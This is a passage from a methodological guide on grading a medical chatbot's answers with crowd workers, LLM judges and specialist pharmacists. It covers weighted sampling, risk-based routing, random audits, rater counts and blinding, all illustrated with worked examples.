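In one of Erdem's examples, the three checks cost 10 cents, 50 cents and $2.50, and the two cheaper ones misclassify 10% and 5% of items. A budget of $200 then pays for 295 of the cheapest checks, 138 of the middle ones and 41 of the best. The benefit of using three tiers depends on their relative prices. When the best check costs 50 times as much as the cheapest and five times as much as the middle one, three tiers reduce the variance by about a third compared with spending everything on the best check. When it costs six times as much as the cheapest and three times as much as the middle one, they increase the variance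 by 13%.

These figures assume that errors in the cheaper checks are independent. That is plausible for a satellite and an aeroplane, but a crowd and a judge may both overlook the same missing warning, in which case the middle tier adds less than the formula predicts.

### Choosing harder answers for specialists

A team can improve on a purely random sample without biasing its estimate by giving some answers a higher chance of going to a specialist, then weighting each specialist grade by the inverse of the answer's chance of selection. An answer with a 10% chance counts ten times, and one with a 50% chance counts twice. Every answer needs a nonzero chance, or the estimate will leave out any errors in the excluded answers.

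Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items. The judge predicts people's ratings well in one (*ρ*² = 0.8) and badly in the other (0.3). To match 200 human ratings, the plan with the fewest ratings takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. By my calculation, using the same rate in both groups would take about 101. Kim finds that varying the rate by group saves up to 12.9% when the judge's quality differs greatly between groups, and barely 2% when the difference is moderate.

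Angelopoulos and colleagues went further and used the cheap grader's uncertainty to set each item's chance of being sent to the expensive grader. In a comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, this reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget. But both graders in that experiment were language models, and the cheap one had learned to imitate the expensive one. On a question-answering data set with human labels, selecting by uncertainty was hardly better than sampling every item at the same rate. Much larger savings would have been possible if the cheap grader's uncertainty had reliably predicted its errors.

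In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of the comparisons tested. The researchers therefore trained a program to predict where the model and people would agree, and used the model's labels only there.

Most of these methods assume that a team doesn't choose new items based on the verdicts it has already seen. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes this assumption for rankings by letting earlier verdicts determine which pair of models people compare next. The method of Unell and colleagues instead estimates how closely a judge's scores track people's, and accepts some bias in return for a smaller average error. The answers it selects aren't a random sample, so a team shouldn't reuse them to estimate an error rate.

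### Routing answers to catch errors

To catch errors, the team needs a trigger, a rule that decides which answers go to a specialist. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers lack a necessary warning, and a pharmacist has time to read 200 answers and catches 70% of the missing warnings in them. The table compares four hypothetical ways to choose the 200.

| How the team chooses | Missing warnings among the 200 | Caught |
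|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 7 |
| Answers on which five crowd graders disagree | 13 | 9 |
| Questions about medicines | 22 | 15 |
| All 150 cases with two medicines from a list of dangerous pairs, plus 50 others at random | 36 | 25 |

The third row selects cases by type of output. It assumes that 400 of the 1,000 questions are about medicines, that these 400 account for 44 of the missing warnings, and that the pharmacist reads a random half of the 400. The last row uses a risk feature, something a program can detect that makes a serious error more likely. A pharmacist lists pairs of medicines such as lithium and ibuprofen, and the program forwards every case in which the question and answer together mention both. The program doesn't have to judge whether the answer's warning is adequate. I assume the list covers 35 of the 50 missing warnings.

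A list covers only what its author thought of. Catching error (e), the false reassurance about the tremor and diarrhoea, would need a different feature, such as a new symptom in someone who takes lithium. Specialists should add features as they find errors the list missed.

### Why lay doubt is a weak trigger

Disagreement does little better than random choice because it mostly reflects false alarms. As in the earlier example, suppose each crowd grader notices a missing warning 1.8% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of answers for something else. With five graders, 29% of the answers that lack a warning will get at least one flag, compared with 23% of the answers with nothing wrong. The other 71% of the dangerous answers will get no flags, so they will look like the safest in the set.

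Asking graders whether they are unsure has the same weakness, because the ibuprofen recommendation doesn't sound odd to them. A grader who marks every medical answer as doubtful doesn't help either, because she sends them all to the pharmacist.

The evidence on lay people's confidence in judging specialist material is indirect. The studies by Afolabi and colleagues and by Hosking and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that lay people's doubts depend a good deal on style, but neither measured how sure people were of their own verdicts.

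A team can measure this in its pilot by asking each lay grader for a verdict and how sure she is of it, from 50% to 100%. For each kind of error, the team checks whether she was less sure of the verdicts she got wrong. If her average confidence is 85% on answers where she overlooked a missing warning and 86% on sound answers, it is useless for routing those errors to specialists. Her confidence may still work for slips, since a grader who hasn't finished checking a sum usually knows it.

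Asking graders factual questions is more useful than asking how confident they are. Questions such as "Does the answer name a medicine?" and "Did you find a source for each claim?" are about things the grader can see, and specialists decide which of her replies matter.

Disagreement among LLM judges can be more informative, because they have some pharmacological knowledge. But *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges with different names or prompts may be near copies of one another, so three matching verdicts may provide no more evidence than one. It also treats judges as something to use only where they help, for example on adversarial or safety-related cases. Some systems escalate a case when a judge's confidence falls below a threshold, which is set to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with human graders. If those graders are lay people, the guarantee doesn't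 cover errors they can't see.

### Random audits

Specialists should spend some of their time grading a random sample of the answers that no trigger selected. Every trigger relies on somebody's idea of where the errors are, so only a random audit can find kinds of error that nobody expected.

In the last row of the routing table, the pharmacist reads 150 risky answers and a random 50 of the remaining 850. Suppose she finds 25 errors in the first group and one in the second. Each answer in the random sample represents 17 answers (850/50), so the chatbot's estimated error rate is (25 + 17)/1,000, or 4.2%. The raw rate, 26 errors in 200 answers or 13%, is misleading because risky answers are overrepresented among those she read. The 4.2% estimate is very rough, because a single error in the random sample counts as 17.

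Many errors may remain even when a small audit finds none. If the pharmacist finds no errors in 50 audited answers, the 95% upper limit on the error rate for that group is still about 6%, or 49 errors among the 850. If 300 audited answers contain no errors, the limit falls to 1%. A team that audits 50 answers a week can reach that limit in six weeks, provided the chatbot and its users don't change in the meantime.

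I would start by spending a quarter of the specialists' time on audits, as in this example. The share can fall once several hundred audits have found little, but it should never reach zero.

### How many specialists per answer

To estimate an error rate, it is usually better to have one specialist grade each answer and cover more answers. If two specialists' verdicts have a correlation of 0.6, grading 200 answers twice is as informative as grading 250 answers once, but the same work could cover 400 answers once. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) weighed the same trade-off for crowd workers who judged descriptions of what single neurons in an AI model respond to. Within their budget, the researchers chose 90 examples per neuron and two raters per example.

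The number of specialists matters even if each answer gets only one grade. *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (Gwet, 2008) points out that measures of agreement vary with the choice of raters as well as items, but the usual formulas account only for the items. Error rates have the same problem. If specialists' individual error rates typically differ from their average by 4 points, a team of three adds a margin of error of about 4.5 points, however many answers they grade, while a team of twelve adds about 2.3. Dividing 200 answers among twelve specialists is therefore safer than dividing them among three. Perhaps 50 of the answers should also be graded by two specialists to measure how often they differ.

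Paying a second specialist to check the riskiest answers for errors can be worthwhile, depending on the cost rule. Suppose two pharmacists separately read the 150 risky answers, 35 of which lack a warning. Each catches 70% of the missing warnings and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers. Both catch about 17 of the missing warnings, only one catches another 15, and both miss three. They also disagree about 11 sound answers. If the team counts only errors that both pharmacists mark, it catches 17, fewer than the 25 one pharmacist would catch alone. The team needs a third specialist to settle the 26 disputed answers, and if she gets them right, it catches 32 of the 35.

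The adjudicator should see both pharmacists' reasons and sources, but not who wrote them. She should be able to call a case unresolved, because some disputes are differences of opinion rather than mistakes. The team should give her a few answers on which the pharmacists agreed. Otherwise she will never see the errors they both missed, and she will know that every answer she reads is in dispute. The team has to keep the original verdicts on file, since adjudicated ones make specialists look more consistent than they are.

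### Hiding the crowd's verdict from specialists

Specialists who grade the random sample should not know what the crowd decided. In case one, suppose seeing "no errors found" leads them to overlook 5 of the 20 errors the crowd missed. They find errors in 16.5% of the shared answers instead of 19%. The crowd's bias appears to be 4.5 points instead of 7, so the final estimate falls from 19.5% to 17%. The crowd also seems more accurate than it is, so the team might decide to use fewer specialists.

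Specialists' grades can also influence the crowd's. Erdem insists on collecting the cheaper classifications first, because changing them to fit the true ones would make them look more accurate than they are. The crowd's grades should therefore be final before any specialist starts.

When the aim is to catch errors, the specialist can still see which slips the crowd marked, but not the crowd's overall verdict or why the answer was sent to her. If she knows an answer was chosen for a random audit, she may expect it to be fine and read it quickly. Mixing audited and routed answers in one queue prevents this.

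### Warning signs and repeating the pilot

Once the design is running, a few changes in the records suggest that something is wrong.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Audits find more errors in answers that the lower tier passed | The triggers miss a new kind of error | Add a risk feature and recheck recent answers |
| Specialists work faster and flag less | Fatigue, or too many routed answers | Plant errors, and send fewer answers |
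| Specialists almost never overrule the crowd | The crowd is good, or the specialists can see its verdicts | Compare with a blind sample |
| The adjudicator nearly always sides with the same person | She recognises a colleague's style, or the other specialist is careless | Have a different adjudicator decide some of the cases |
| The crowd's verdicts predict the specialists' less well | The chatbot now makes fewer slips | Repeat the pilot |

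The last sign is easy to misread, because the crowd may be working as well as ever. Suppose a new version of the chatbot from case two makes 80% fewer of the errors that the crowd can find, and just as many of the others. Of 200 shared answers, both groups now flag 7, the crowd alone flags 2 and the specialists alone flag 4. The combined data are now worth only about 1.5 times the specialist sample, down from 3.4.

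A correction measured on one version can't be carried over to the next either. If the team keeps adding 7 points to the crowd's rate, as in case one, and the crowd finds 4% of a new version's answers wrong, the team will estimate an error rate of 11%, whatever the real rate is.

The team should therefore repeat the pilot whenever the developer releases a new model, the software checkers change, people start asking about different subjects, or the team brings in a new group of graders or a new LLM judge. Between pilots, the shared random answers give an early warning without extra work.

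New specialists make results harder to compare with earlier ones. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts graded models on business decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. Such a study also becomes harder to extend to newer models as the organisation loses access to the original experts. A team can prepare by keeping about 50 old answers for every new specialist to grade without seeing the earlier verdicts. If the new specialists find errors in 24% of these answers and the old ones found 18%, stricter grading may explain part of any apparent decline in the chatbot.
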